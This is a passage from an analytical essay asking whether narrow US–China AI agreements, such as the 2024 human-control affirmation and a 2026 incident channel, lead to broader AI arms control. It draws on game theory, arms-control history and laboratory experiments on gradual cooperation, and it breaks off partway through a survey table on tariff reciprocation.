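# Whether narrow US–China AI agreements lead to broader AI arms control

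## The claim that small agreements lead to larger ones

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and each sees it as a source of military strength. Both governments also worry that AI could cause accidents and misunderstandings, especially involving nuclear weapons. Since 2024 they have reached a few small agreements on AI, but none limits the AI systems that either country may build.

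Many people who support the small agreements hope that larger ones will follow. They reason that officials who have settled an easy matter will find a hard one easier. The building-block theory, that small agreements between rivals cause larger ones later, may be right. But perhaps governments sign small agreements when they are already getting on, and large ones then follow, or fail to, for other reasons.

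As of December 2026 there is little evidence to test this claim. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons (the human-control affirmation). In September 2026 President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to hold an AI dialogue and to set up a line for alerts about AI incidents (the incident channel). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the two as a single item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had reached a further understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Yang and Wang (2026), in a report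 for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), write that Xi called for AI to stay under human control, but they mention no agreement about military decisions.

### Arms control and the smaller things near it

Arms control is an agreement between states to limit the number, type, location or use of their weapons. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. It expired in February 2026 with no successor, which Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes largely to the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up. Arms control agreements are uncommon. In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, which is fewer than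 one a year and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. New START let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. Each also monitored the other with its own satellites, which arms controllers call national technical means.

A confidence-building measure (CBM), such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, makes states less likely to misread each other but doesn't limit their weapons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) counts steps a state takes alone as well as joint ones. The incident channel is a CBM. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) concludes that the September accord is not arms control. She writes that it would not restrain either country's AI development or shift the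 balance of AI power between them, and that it includes no verification or enforcement.

A narrow agreement covers one limited matter and constrains little of what either side wants to do. The human-control affirmation is an example. Governments have found it fairly easy to disavow the idea of an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, as Perry World House observes, but they have not formally committed to renouncing it. Many CBMs are also narrow agreements, but the terms are not interchangeable. The affirmation, for example, created no phone line and no duty to notify anybody.

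Broader AI arms control would mean mutual, checkable limits on developing, deploying or using militarily important AI. So far, such limits have only been proposed. In one scenario, known as Plan A, the two countries declare their computing power to each other and pause the training of AI models by 2029. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, calls such scenarios "wide-eyed". Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants milder agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers even that too much for the present talks, and treats a dialogue on reducing risk as a separate undertaking from a negotiation over limits.

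A training pause would raise most of the difficulties of arms control that a phone line between the two governments avoids. Each country would have to give up something it badly wants, and each would need some way of seeing into the other's data centres to check that it had really paused.

### Four pathways from small to large

Versions of the claim that small agreements lead to larger ones appear in both Chinese and American writing. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published a call for "incremental trust-building through practical cooperation", with the Cold War hotlines as precedent. *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, published by Tech Policy Press, presents confidence-building measures (CBMs) at the AI dialogue as first steps toward a system in which AI models must pass safety certification before companies may host them. Ashford's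 *Build Cooperation Cycles, Not Security Spirals* (2021) made the general case for CBMs with China and Russia before AI was much of an issue between governments.

The theory requires only that a small agreement make a large one more likely than it would otherwise have been in the same circumstances, not that every small agreement grow into a large one. A small agreement could have this effect in at least four ways, each with different requirements.

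The most familiar argument is that small agreements build trust. If Beijing keeps a small promise, Washington has some reason to think that Beijing will keep others, and may risk more next time. But this works only if Beijing was tempted to break the promise and Washington would have noticed if it had. Washington learns nothing if an untrustworthy government would have kept the promise just as readily. A costly signal is an act that such a government would be unlikely to perform, and the human-control affirmation is a poor one. It is easy to renounce something that few governments admit to wanting, and neither side can inspect the other's nuclear command system to check compliance.

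Some writers think the two countries can cooperate on AI without trusting each other. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that cooperation requires mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. A contributor to China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based website, calls strategic trust on AI unrealistic and would settle for a shared understanding of risk. If they are right, cooperation has better prospects than the bad state of relations suggests, but the building-block theory has to rely on mechanisms other than trust, its best-known one.

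Channels are one of these. An accord can leave behind named officials, telephone numbers, an agreed glossary and a known way of calling a meeting, which the next negotiation can use even if neither side's opinion of the other has improved. The September 2026 summit could leave behind the incident channel and a memorandum on crisis communication, which the two militaries agreed to conclude as soon as possible. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay from China Focus by the student Charlie Andrade, estimates that a channel for incidents in AI-assisted command systems would need only one empowered official on each side. A channel with so few people would be easy to set up, but either side could also easily leave it unanswered.

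A third way small agreements can lead to larger ones is by making talks a habit. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in the title of *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Officials who run a dialogue have staff, a budget and a reason to want the next meeting, so after some years a leader who wishes to cancel it will face opposition inside the government. But a habit requires repeated meetings, and when ChinaTalk looked ahead to the new dialogue in 2026, the two governments had not held one on AI safety for two years.

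Finally, experts on the two sides may agree on what the danger is and advise their governments accordingly. A contributor to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* reports that many Chinese and American experts share similar concerns whatever their politics. Andrade's China Focus essay takes civil aviation as the model. Technicians first agreed on common measurements, and governments then decided how to act on the results. Andrade wants engineers on the joint international committee for AI standards to do the same for dangerous capabilities in AI models.

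Shared ideas among experts support the building-block theory only where the small agreement itself brought the experts together or gave them something they would not otherwise have had. The theory's supporters tend to overlook this. Much of the expert conversation takes place outside government. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, counts 12 unofficial dialogues between Chinese and Western experts. If those dialogues persuade governments to sign a small agreement now and a large one later, the small agreement did not help bring about the large one.

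### What else could explain the pattern

The same problem arises far beyond expert dialogues. A third factor, such as a crisis or a change of leader, can produce both the small agreement and the large one. In the doctoral dissertation *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2014) argues that leadership changes and public unrest make arms control between adversaries more likely. A new leader might want a hotline in the first year and a treaty in the third, and it would look as if the hotline had led to the treaty.

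The AI accord of September 2026 was one of eight items on a list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It came seventh, after a tariff reduction on US$30 billion of goods and cooperation against narcotics, and just before the arrival of two giant pandas at Zoo Atlanta. Both leaders wanted a successful visit, so they had reasons to approve all eight. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the same political mood could later produce a larger AI agreement, even if the first accord did nothing to bring it about.

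Two other claims treat the small agreement as an obstacle to a larger one. One is substitution, in which a small agreement takes the place of a larger one by satisfying the demand for action. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, has linked the return of confidence-building measures (CBMs) to the political difficulty of making or keeping treaties and bans. CBMs are non-binding, and in the United States they do not need the approval of Congress. This link is consistent with substitution but falls well short of establishing it, because a CBM displaces nothing if no treaty was on offer. Substitution occurs only where leaders could have secured a larger agreement but stopped because announcing the small one had already earned them the credit.

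The lulling effect is a fall in vigilance or defence effort because an agreement makes a danger seem handled. It would weaken budgets and contingency plans, whereas substitution deprives a country of a better treaty. American chip policy showed little sign of lulling around the Shenzhen meeting. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips that week, and Bessent insisted that the understanding on human involvement had no bearing on the competition, according to AsiaOne.

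One can also favour narrow accords without expecting them to lead to larger ones. A writer for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks that binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now, and recommends that each country make progress on AI safety separately. If an incident channel even once prevents a malfunction from being mistaken for an attack, it will have been worth setting up, whether or not arms control follows. This view is compatible with the building-block theory, but a narrow accord that is useful now and requires little of either country can be justified without that theory. The theory matters when someone asks for a larger concession, such as relaxing an export control or delaying a weapons programme, on the ground that the small accord will lead to a large one.

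### Why the order of events proves little

Small agreements are easier to reach than large ones, so they usually come first. A historian who works backwards from almost any major treaty will therefore find a minor accord that preceded it. Small accords that no larger agreement followed would count against the theory that one leads to the other, but few people write histories of them.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading the order of events can be. In a set of 100 periods from various rivalries, relations are warm in half and cold in the other half. Small agreements have no effect on large ones, but warm relations make both more common.

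| Relations | Small accord signed? | Periods | Large accord follows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Yes | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Warm | No | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Cold | Yes | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Cold | No | 40 | 4 | 10% |

Across all rows, 17 of the 50 periods with a small accord are followed by a large one (34 per cent), compared with 8 of the 50 periods without a small accord (16 per cent). Large accords are thus about twice as common after small ones, even though small ones have no effect in this hypothetical world. Only comparing periods within the warm group, or within the cold group, shows that lack of effect.

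The error can also run the other way. Governments sometimes agree to a hotline because relations are too bad for anything more ambitious. Small agreements would then be most common when a treaty is least likely, and would look useless even if they helped. Sometimes the large agreement explains the small one, because leaders who have already decided on a treaty may sign something minor as a first step.

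Statistics could settle much of this if there were hundreds of well-documented cases. Vaynman's data cover three centuries and include about 225 arms control agreements, but these are of many kinds and between many kinds of rivals. There is also no reliable way to measure how good relations between states are.

### Four tests

The alternative is to examine particular pairs of agreements, one narrow and one broader, for evidence that the first influenced the second. There is no broader US–China agreement on AI yet, so most of the evidence has to come from agreements on other weapons and between other rivals. The same four questions apply to each pair.

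The claim is stronger if later negotiators used the earlier accord, for example by copying its definitions, extending its terms to new weapons or citing its record of compliance to win over sceptics at home. Resemblance alone is weaker evidence. Lonergan thinks the Chinese statement of September 2026 that AI must stay under human control echoes the 2024 affirmation, but a phrase that suits both governments can recur without anyone relying on the earlier agreement. The evidence would be stronger if governments took up a proposal, attributed by the newsletter AI Safety in China to Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, to extend the nuclear consensus to other nuclear powers.

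Whether the same people or channels carried over bears most directly on the channel and habit pathways. It can also show that an agreement grew out of different talks than expected. US officials proposed the 2026 AI dialogue at a meeting between Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade talks. This suggests that the dialogue grew out of the trade channel at least as much as the 2024 AI talks.

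Small agreements build toward larger ones only if the commitments become more demanding. A commitment is more demanding if it forbids something a government would otherwise do, or if it lets the other side check compliance. Broader wording can hide a lack of progress on both. In one interview, Bessent spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" and of no "major military operation" starting without a human. The first would rule out drones that pick their own targets, which militaries want, while the second would rule out very little.

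The most important question is whether the later accord would probably have happened without the small one. The answer is never certain, because no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. But it would suggest that the small accord was unnecessary if another cause was strong enough to produce the later agreement by itself, if a similar pair of rivals reached one without the first step, or if documents show that leaders had already settled on the larger goal. Hotlines are hard to judge because governments tend to set them up after a serious scare, which may have been enough to make them resume negotiations.

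## Theoretical models of step-by-step cooperation between rivals

Theorists worked out how rivals might cooperate in small steps long before governments negotiated over AI. They disagree about why a small step should help, and therefore about which ones are worth taking.

### Going first without an agreement

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood published *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He believed that the United States and the Soviet Union misread each other's defensive moves as threats, and that either could start to reverse this by making concessions on its own. He called the method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction (GRIT).

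A government that follows GRIT first declares that it intends to reduce tension. Before each concession, it announces what it will do and when, and invites the rival to do something in return without insisting on it. It then acts on schedule even if the rival has not replied. It continues for a long time, despite crises elsewhere, and takes larger risks only as the rival reciprocates. It keeps its nuclear deterrent throughout. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, Osgood wanted each concession to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, and President John F. Kennedy knew Osgood's book.

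The announcements matter because a rival can explain away almost any concession. If Moscow withdraws some old tanks without comment, Washington may conclude that they were due for scrap. GCSP (2025), a Geneva security policy centre, warns that a surprise concession can even raise tension, and that the other side may see an unexplained one as weakness and exploit it. The fixed schedule also makes a concession harder to dismiss as a bargaining ploy, because the government makes it without getting anything back.

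GRIT is a theory of unilateral acts, so it supports the building-block theory only indirectly. In Osgood's model, a government takes a risk before its rival has done anything, whereas governments that sign an accord have usually bargained until neither risks much. By his reasoning, a country would reduce suspicion more by halting one weapons test and inviting its rival to reciprocate than by signing a joint declaration.

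Osgood hoped that negotiations would gain momentum from such concessions. The United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), also thinks that unilateral initiatives can form the basis for formal agreements, even between states too distrustful to work together on shared interests. It cautions, however, that this may happen late or indirectly. The Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A ‘Reassurance Spiral’ in US-China Relations* applies a similar idea to Washington and Beijing, in the hope that gestures by each will gradually make the other less suspicious. But a government whose first five concessions have gone unanswered can't tell whether GRIT has failed or just needs more time. Psychologists have tested GRIT in laboratory games, where the experimenter decides when the game ends.

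### Splitting a large bargain into small ones

The economist Thomas Schelling, writing in the 1950s, imagined two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same. If one pays first, the other may keep its money, so quite possibly neither pays. Schelling's solution was to split each gift into small instalments, paid in turn. With ten instalments of $100,000, neither party risks more than $100,000 at a time, and cheating ends the exchange. Each party needs to believe only that the other wants the exchange to continue, not that the other is honest. This is close to the mutual self-interest that the Center for American Progress recommends as a basis for cooperation on AI.

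Schelling also thought that minor negotiations were useful practice for major ones. They let each side show that it understands the long-term value of good faith. They also make it easier to propose talks, which can be hard for reasons that have little to do with trust. A government that proposes talks on a major issue may look desperate for a deal and then have to concede more to get one. If the two sides bargain regularly, a new proposal looks routine. Schelling worried that if East and West settled everything except the ultimate question of territory and armaments, they might find it impossible even to open talks on that.

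Step-by-step cooperation suits agreements whose concessions can be divided into useful parts. A country can scrap missiles ten at a time, for example, but can't usefully reveal a secret in parts. Each side must also be able to see that the other has completed its step. If both know which step is the last, each has a reason to cheat on it because there is no later cooperation to lose. Expecting this, each may cheat on the step before, and so on back to the first. The method is therefore safest when there will always be something more to negotiate.

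The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce, because a cheater has more to lose, but they also bargain harder over terms they will have to live with. If Washington and Beijing expect their first real AI agreement to set the pattern for all later ones, they may fight over it as hard as they would over a broad agreement. A small agreement may therefore be easier to reach if nobody calls it a first step.

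Joel Watson modelled partners who are unsure of each other's motives. They jointly decide how much is at stake at each stage of the relationship, and each then chooses whether to cooperate or betray. *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that the best arrangements generally start with low stakes and raise them over time. Good partners can come to cooperate however pessimistic they are at first, and bad ones soon reveal themselves. The pace of the increase matters because a bad partner who expects much higher stakes later has a reason to cooperate now. Partners may also want to change the schedule once they have gained some confidence, but *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) shows that a plan to start small can survive even when they are free to change it.

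Companies take a similar step-by-step approach when they buy from an unfamiliar foreign supplier. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) models a firm that can place a large order at once, try a small one first, or look for another supplier. Starting small is best when the prospects are moderate. The firm should place the large order if the prospects are excellent and look elsewhere if they are poor. Starting small also becomes more attractive as finding another supplier gets more expensive. The United States and China are an extreme case because neither has another superpower to negotiate with.

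Rauch and Watson add that a buyer learns more from a trial order the more it resembles the product the buyer eventually wants in bulk. Someone who plans to buy 100,000 coats would learn more from ordering a few coats than from ordering buttons. By the same reasoning, a trial inspection of one data centre would give Washington better evidence of whether Beijing would accept a verifiable pause in AI training than years of calls on an incident line. The comparison with firms is limited because Rauch and Watson's buyer mainly wants to know whether the supplier can do the job, while governments also worry about intentions, which are easier to fake than capability.

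### Spillover from one field to another

In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), the political scientist Ernst Haas studied the European Coal and Steel Community, which put six countries' coal and steel industries under a common authority. He expected cooperation in one field to create pressure for cooperation in the next, a process he called spillover. For example, a common market in coal works badly if governments can still favour their own producers through railway freight rates, so governments that want the coal market to succeed have a reason to coordinate transport too. Meanwhile, businesses and trade unions would start to lobby the new authority and get used to dealing with it. Spillover can work even if the governments trust each other no more than they did at the start.

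Spillover worked much less well in defence. In 1954 the French National Assembly rejected a treaty that would have created a common army for the same six countries, and they integrated their trade instead. Another political scientist, Stanley Hoffmann, argued in the 1960s that governments will pool control over economic matters, where they can share out gains and losses, but not over matters they think national survival depends on. Haas later accepted that spillover was less automatic than he had supposed. The six countries were also friendly and had a common authority whose staff wanted it to grow, while Washington and Beijing have no such authority.

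A weaker kind of spillover is possible between rivals. The officials who run the incident channel may find that they can't warn each other usefully until they agree on what counts as an incident, and then on what a warning should contain. One small agreement would thus create a need for others. This pressure would lead toward better warnings, but it seems unlikely to lead two governments to limit their AI systems unless they had some other reason to.

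### What a kept promise reveals

The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed the standard model of how rivals come to trust each other. Each state in the model is either trustworthy, meaning it would rather return cooperation than exploit it, or untrustworthy. A state cannot see directly which kind it faces, and its trust is the probability it assigns to the other being trustworthy. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

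As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that a large deal is worth 3 to a country if its rival honours it and −7 if the rival cheats. If the country's trust, meaning the probability it assigns to the rival honouring the deal, is *t*, the deal's expected value is 3*t* − 7(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *t* is above 0.7. The country's trust is only 0.4, so it refuses.

The two sign a small accord instead, and the rival keeps it. Assume that every trustworthy state would have signed and kept the accord, and that a share *q* of untrustworthy states would have done the same. Bayes' rule then gives the country's new level of trust:

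new trust = *t* / (*t* + (1 − *t*)*q*)

If 95 per cent of untrustworthy states would also have kept the accord, trust rises from 0.4 to 0.41. If only 20 per cent would have, it rises to 0.77, and the country can accept the large deal straight away.

| Untrustworthy states that would keep each small accord | Trust after one accord | Accords needed to pass 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.41 | 25 |
| 80% | 0.45 | 6 |
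| 50% | 0.57 | 2 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 1 |

The row for 80 per cent is the most encouraging for the building-block theory. Each accord is a weak test, but six together are enough, and trust reaches 0.72. This result rests on the generous assumption that the steps are independent, so that an untrustworthy state that passed the first test is still 20 per cent likely to fail the second. If instead 80 per cent of untrustworthy states are patient and will keep every small accord while they wait for the large one, the first accord exposes the impatient 20 per cent and later ones expose nobody. Trust then stays at 0.45 however many small accords follow.

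The example also assumes that trustworthy states always comply. In practice, a ministry may miss a deadline or a local commander may ignore an order. If trustworthy states kept 90 per cent of accords and untrustworthy ones 80 per cent, the country would need 11 successes in a row, and even a trustworthy rival would manage that less than a third of the time. The example assumes too that the country can see whether the rival complied, that the rival's character doesn't change when its leaders do, and that a state which is honest about one matter is honest about others. It leaves out the military secrets that checking might expose and any shift in power between accords.

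The share *q* is the hardest part to explain, because an untrustworthy state chooses how to behave. Kydd's model deals with this by having the two states meet twice, usually with less at stake the first time. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives a version with simple payoffs. Either kind of state gets 0 if both compete and loses 1 if it cooperates while the other exploits it. A trustworthy state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other, and these two payoffs are reversed for an untrustworthy state.

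With these payoffs, a trustworthy state whose trust is only 0.2 would not risk cooperating in the second round without earlier reassurance. The first round can provide it only if its stakes are between 40 and about 67 per cent of those in the second. Below that range, untrustworthy states begin to cooperate too, because it is worth giving up a small gain now to exploit the other state later. Above it, trustworthy states become too afraid to cooperate. At a trust level of 0.1, the range shrinks to 20 to 25 per cent.

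The exact percentages depend on the payoffs, but a usable range always exists, so Kydd concluded that trustworthy states can reassure each other however suspicious they are at first. Yoder and Haynes found that laboratory players cooperated less often than this predicts. The result also supports narrow agreements less than it seems to, because their stakes will usually be too low to deter an untrustworthy state from joining in.

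Park (2022), *Essays on the Theory of Bargaining and Economics of Matching Platforms*, raises a different objection in a chapter written with the political scientist Robert Trager. The United States and North Korea have at times cooperated on lesser issues, yet they still mistrust each other. Kydd's argument implies that cooperating on a minor border matter could soon build enough trust for them to deal with nuclear arsenals. Park and Trager argue that this fails because rivals have to bargain while they build trust. A state that shows it is eager to cooperate also shows that conflict would hurt it badly, and the other side can use this to demand better terms. In one of their examples, a state that cooperates gets a quarter of the gains under negotiation, while one that refuses gets three quarters. Even trustworthy states therefore have a reason to hold back, and no single step can fully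 distinguish them from untrustworthy ones.

However, bargaining can help when trust is low. Weakening its own bargaining position already hurts a state, so it can demonstrate good faith with a smaller step than Kydd's model would require. Park and Trager find that in many cases building trust gradually leaves both sides better off. But they also find cases where it is better to start with the most important issue, especially when both the benefits of cooperation and the gains from betrayal are large. Their example is the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, who visited the Israeli parliament in 1977 and signed a peace treaty two years later. The later Oslo talks between Israel and the Palestinians proceeded gradually and left the status of Jerusalem until last.

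### When promises are easy to keep

Supporters of small agreements often point out that both sides have complied with them. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) use an analogy to explain why this may mean very little. A school board member finds that the orchestras in her district make few mistakes even though they have cut their rehearsals by 75 per cent, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states tend to choose treaties that are easy to keep, and rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect somebody to break.

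Downs and his co-authors argue that the important feature of an agreement is its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States can gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, so these agreements need stronger punishments. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of a two-period punishment is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even a threat to abandon cooperation for ever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Years of perfect compliance with the 5 per cent cut would therefore be poor evidence that the two countries could sustain a 30 per cent cut.

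The history of arms control gives Downs and colleagues some support. The 1972 SALT interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which Downs and colleagues consider the most ambitious arms control agreement up to their time, also had the most violations. The treaties that cut arsenals around the end of the Cold War are harder for them to explain, because the cuts were deep and the treaties had no provisions for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet Union was changing so much that it might have made many of the cuts anyway.

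Their opponents, including the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, think states seldom break agreements on purpose. They blame most violations on vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and prefer consultation and technical help to punishment. Downs writes in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that this school considers formal enforcement provisions almost irrelevant. If the school is right, a shallow agreement can deepen as the parties clarify its wording and learn to administer it.

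The 1987 Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer is a good test. Industrial countries agreed to halve their use of ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Downs and colleagues cite economists who think the protocol largely wrote down cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. In 1990, the parties agreed in London to phase out the main CFCs, using the regular meetings and the procedure for tightening limits that the protocol had set up. But by then scientists had firmer evidence that CFCs were to blame, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. The 1987 agreement probably made the larger one quicker and easier to reach, but it did not by itself make governments want it.

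Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices, domestic politics and new ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. But they find that where cooperation has steadily deepened, as in world trade and the European Union, enforcement has grown stronger too. Under the earlier trade system, for example, an accused country could veto retaliation against it, whereas the World Trade Organization made retaliation against rule-breakers almost automatic. A series of accords that demanded more each time, with no better way to detect or punish cheating, would therefore be a bad sign.

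### Which small agreements should lead further

On Kydd's account, a small agreement should lead to broader ones if keeping it is a costly signal that the other side can observe. The human-control affirmation does not meet this condition, and the incident channel is a less clear case. Any government can easily set up a telephone line, so agreeing to one should build little trust. But a government that used the line to report an embarrassing failure of its own AI system, before anyone else had noticed, would be giving a rival something to exploit. An untrustworthy government would be more likely to keep quiet, so the first honest report should build more trust than the agreement to create the channel.

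Small agreements should also do more to bring about a broad one if they require the same kinds of commitments. The two countries could comply perfectly with narcotics accords for decades without learning whether either would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Small agreements should also help more if they set a date for the next step. Schelling's instalments work only while each side expects another, so a country that cheats on a declaration with no follow-up has nothing to lose.

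The theorists disagree about how much to risk at the start. Osgood and Schelling would begin with steps small enough to be safe, but in Kydd's model a step that is safe for everyone gives neither side new information about whether the other can be trusted. Kydd's model covers only trust, however, and leaves out communication channels and habits of cooperation. If safe agreements have helped later negotiators, these are the most likely explanation.

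## Laboratory experiments and statistics on gradual cooperation

Unlike historians, experimenters can assign low starting stakes at random. If the players who start with low stakes later cooperate more, a third factor such as a change of leader can't explain the difference. But the players are mostly students, and the sums are small. Statistical studies examine real governments but lack random assignment.

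### Games against a conciliatory opponent

Psychologists began testing GRIT, Osgood's strategy of announced unilateral concessions, within a few years of his book. In *Inducing Trust* (1968), Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick used a game that resembled an arms race. Players held missiles and could convert them into factories. Both did well if both converted, but a player who kept more missiles could profit at the other's expense. Some players faced each other, while others unknowingly faced a scripted opponent that either matched their disarmament or went slightly further. Players facing the more generous script cooperated more than real pairs did, especially when the opponent honestly announced its next move. Matching also worked well, so generosity may not have been the main reason they cooperated.

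In 1978 the psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed experiments relevant to Osgood's recommendations and found support for many of them. People cooperated more with an opponent who announced cooperative intentions and then acted on them repeatedly.

In one experiment, 96 people played against a simulated opponent that cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds. In the next block of rounds, it continued this way with some players. With others, it announced and followed a conciliatory policy, with some retaliation when they took advantage. Players facing the conciliatory policy cooperated more, even those who chose second and could have exploited the opponent safely.

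Earlier retaliation seems to affect how players respond to promises of cooperation. In another game, players first penalised an opponent. The opponent retaliated with a heavier, lighter or equal penalty, or not at all, and then began to promise cooperation. Players who had received an equal penalty responded better at first than those who had received a fixed large or small one. The advantage faded, probably because the opponent kept cooperating even when players exploited it.

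These experiments show how people respond to GRIT once someone is carrying it out. They can't show whether a government could sustain it, because the experimenter set the conciliatory side's strategy and no legislature could cancel it partway through. The stakes were also lower, since a player who trusted the wrong opponent lost only points, while a government could lose a war.

### Raising the stakes step by step

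GRIT's concessions are unilateral, so a closer test of the building-block theory would have both sides cooperate on something small before trying something large. *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test with 256 people, mostly students, at Renmin University in Beijing. They played in groups of four. In each of 12 periods, every player received 20 points and decided whether to give a fixed number of them, the stake, to a common project. If all four gave, each got back double the stake. If anyone refused, those who had given lost their stake.

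The three main treatments differed only in the first six periods. In the last six, every group faced the same high stake, which was 14 points in most sessions.

| Stake in periods 1–6 | Groups | Succeeded in period 7 | Succeeded in period 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 points | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Rising from 2 to 12 points | 18 | 12 | 11 |

By the sixth period, about 70 per cent of the groups playing for 2 points were succeeding, a similar share to the groups whose stakes were rising gradually. When the stake jumped from 2 to 14 points, fewer than half of the successful groups kept succeeding. Among successful groups whose stakes rose gradually, more than 90 per cent kept succeeding after each increase. Over the last six periods, the groups whose stake had jumped did not do significantly better than groups that had faced the high stake from the start.

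This is encouraging for gradual cooperation but less so for a series of narrow agreements. Six successes at the lowest stake did little to prepare players for the highest one. By analogy, years of working hotlines might do little to prepare the US and China to limit AI training unless they had also reached agreements of intermediate difficulty. After failing in one period, a group succeeded in the next less than 20 per cent of the time, which suggests that a botched first step could be worse than none.

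Ye and colleagues then reshuffled the players into new groups. Those who had been on the gradual path were more willing to give at first (86 per cent, against 74 per cent of the others), but the difference had gone by the second period, after they had played with partners who had had a different experience. If officials behave similarly, trust between two negotiating teams may not last long after an election or a purge replaces some of their members.

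The game leaves out the temptation to cheat, which is the main obstacle to arms control. A player who expected the other three to give did best by giving too, so the only reason to hold back was doubt that the others would give. A government that expects its rival to pause AI training may still gain by secretly continuing its own.

*Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018) studies a game that includes this temptation. Two people play a prisoners' dilemma twice. In each round, a player can keep the stake or give the partner three times as much. Both do better if both give than if both keep, but each does best by keeping the stake while the other gives. The stakes in the two rounds add up to 10 points, and a pair can risk most of them in the first round or save most for the second.

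In five earlier sessions run by Andreoni and Samuelson, with 22 players each, a computer divided the stakes at random. In three new sessions of the same size, the players proposed the division themselves and the computer picked one partner's proposal. Players changed partners after every game. In the two 20-game sessions, the share of players who usually started small rose from 36 per cent in the first six games to 54 per cent in the last six. In the 40-game session, it rose from 45 to 64 per cent. People can therefore learn to start small without being told to.

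Pairs earned most when they risked between a third and 40 per cent of the total stakes in the first round, so the best first step was at least half as large as the second. According to the estimates for the random sessions, pairs earned less when they risked only a tenth at first than when they split the stakes evenly between the rounds. This fits Kydd's argument that a step too small to tempt an untrustworthy partner reveals little about whether a partner can be trusted.

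Players also earned about 10 per cent more in the last ten games when they chose the stakes themselves than when a computer chose them. This was partly because they chose better divisions, but moderate divisions also earned more when players, rather than the computer, had picked them. In those ten games, players who learned that their partner had also proposed a moderate division were more likely to cooperate, although this effect did not appear over all 20 games. Proposing to start with a modest but real risk may therefore itself signal a willingness to cooperate.

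Starting small helped, but cooperation remained uncommon. Each point that a player gives away adds the same amount to the pair's total earnings, so average payoffs measure how much people cooperated. In the last ten games, players gave away about 11 per cent of the points at stake when a computer set the stakes and about 17 per cent when the players set them.

### What Americans and Chinese say about reciprocating

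Governments also have to consider how a concession will look at home. In *Deescalating a Trade War*, Quek and Yeung (2026) surveyed 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese in the spring of 2023. They asked respondents to imagine a trade war in 2025 in which one country removes tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods. The other country then removes tariffs on $150 billion, $100 billion or $50 billion of goods, or on none. Quek and Yeung assigned these versions at random and asked whether people approved of how their own country had handled the situation.

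When their own country had made the first concession, approval depended on the rival's reply:

| Rival removes tariffs on | Americans approving | Chinese approving |
|---|---|---|
| $150 billion of goods | 77% | 76% |
| $100 billion | 79% | 76% |
| $50 billion | 63% | 67% |
| Nothing | 60% | 63% |

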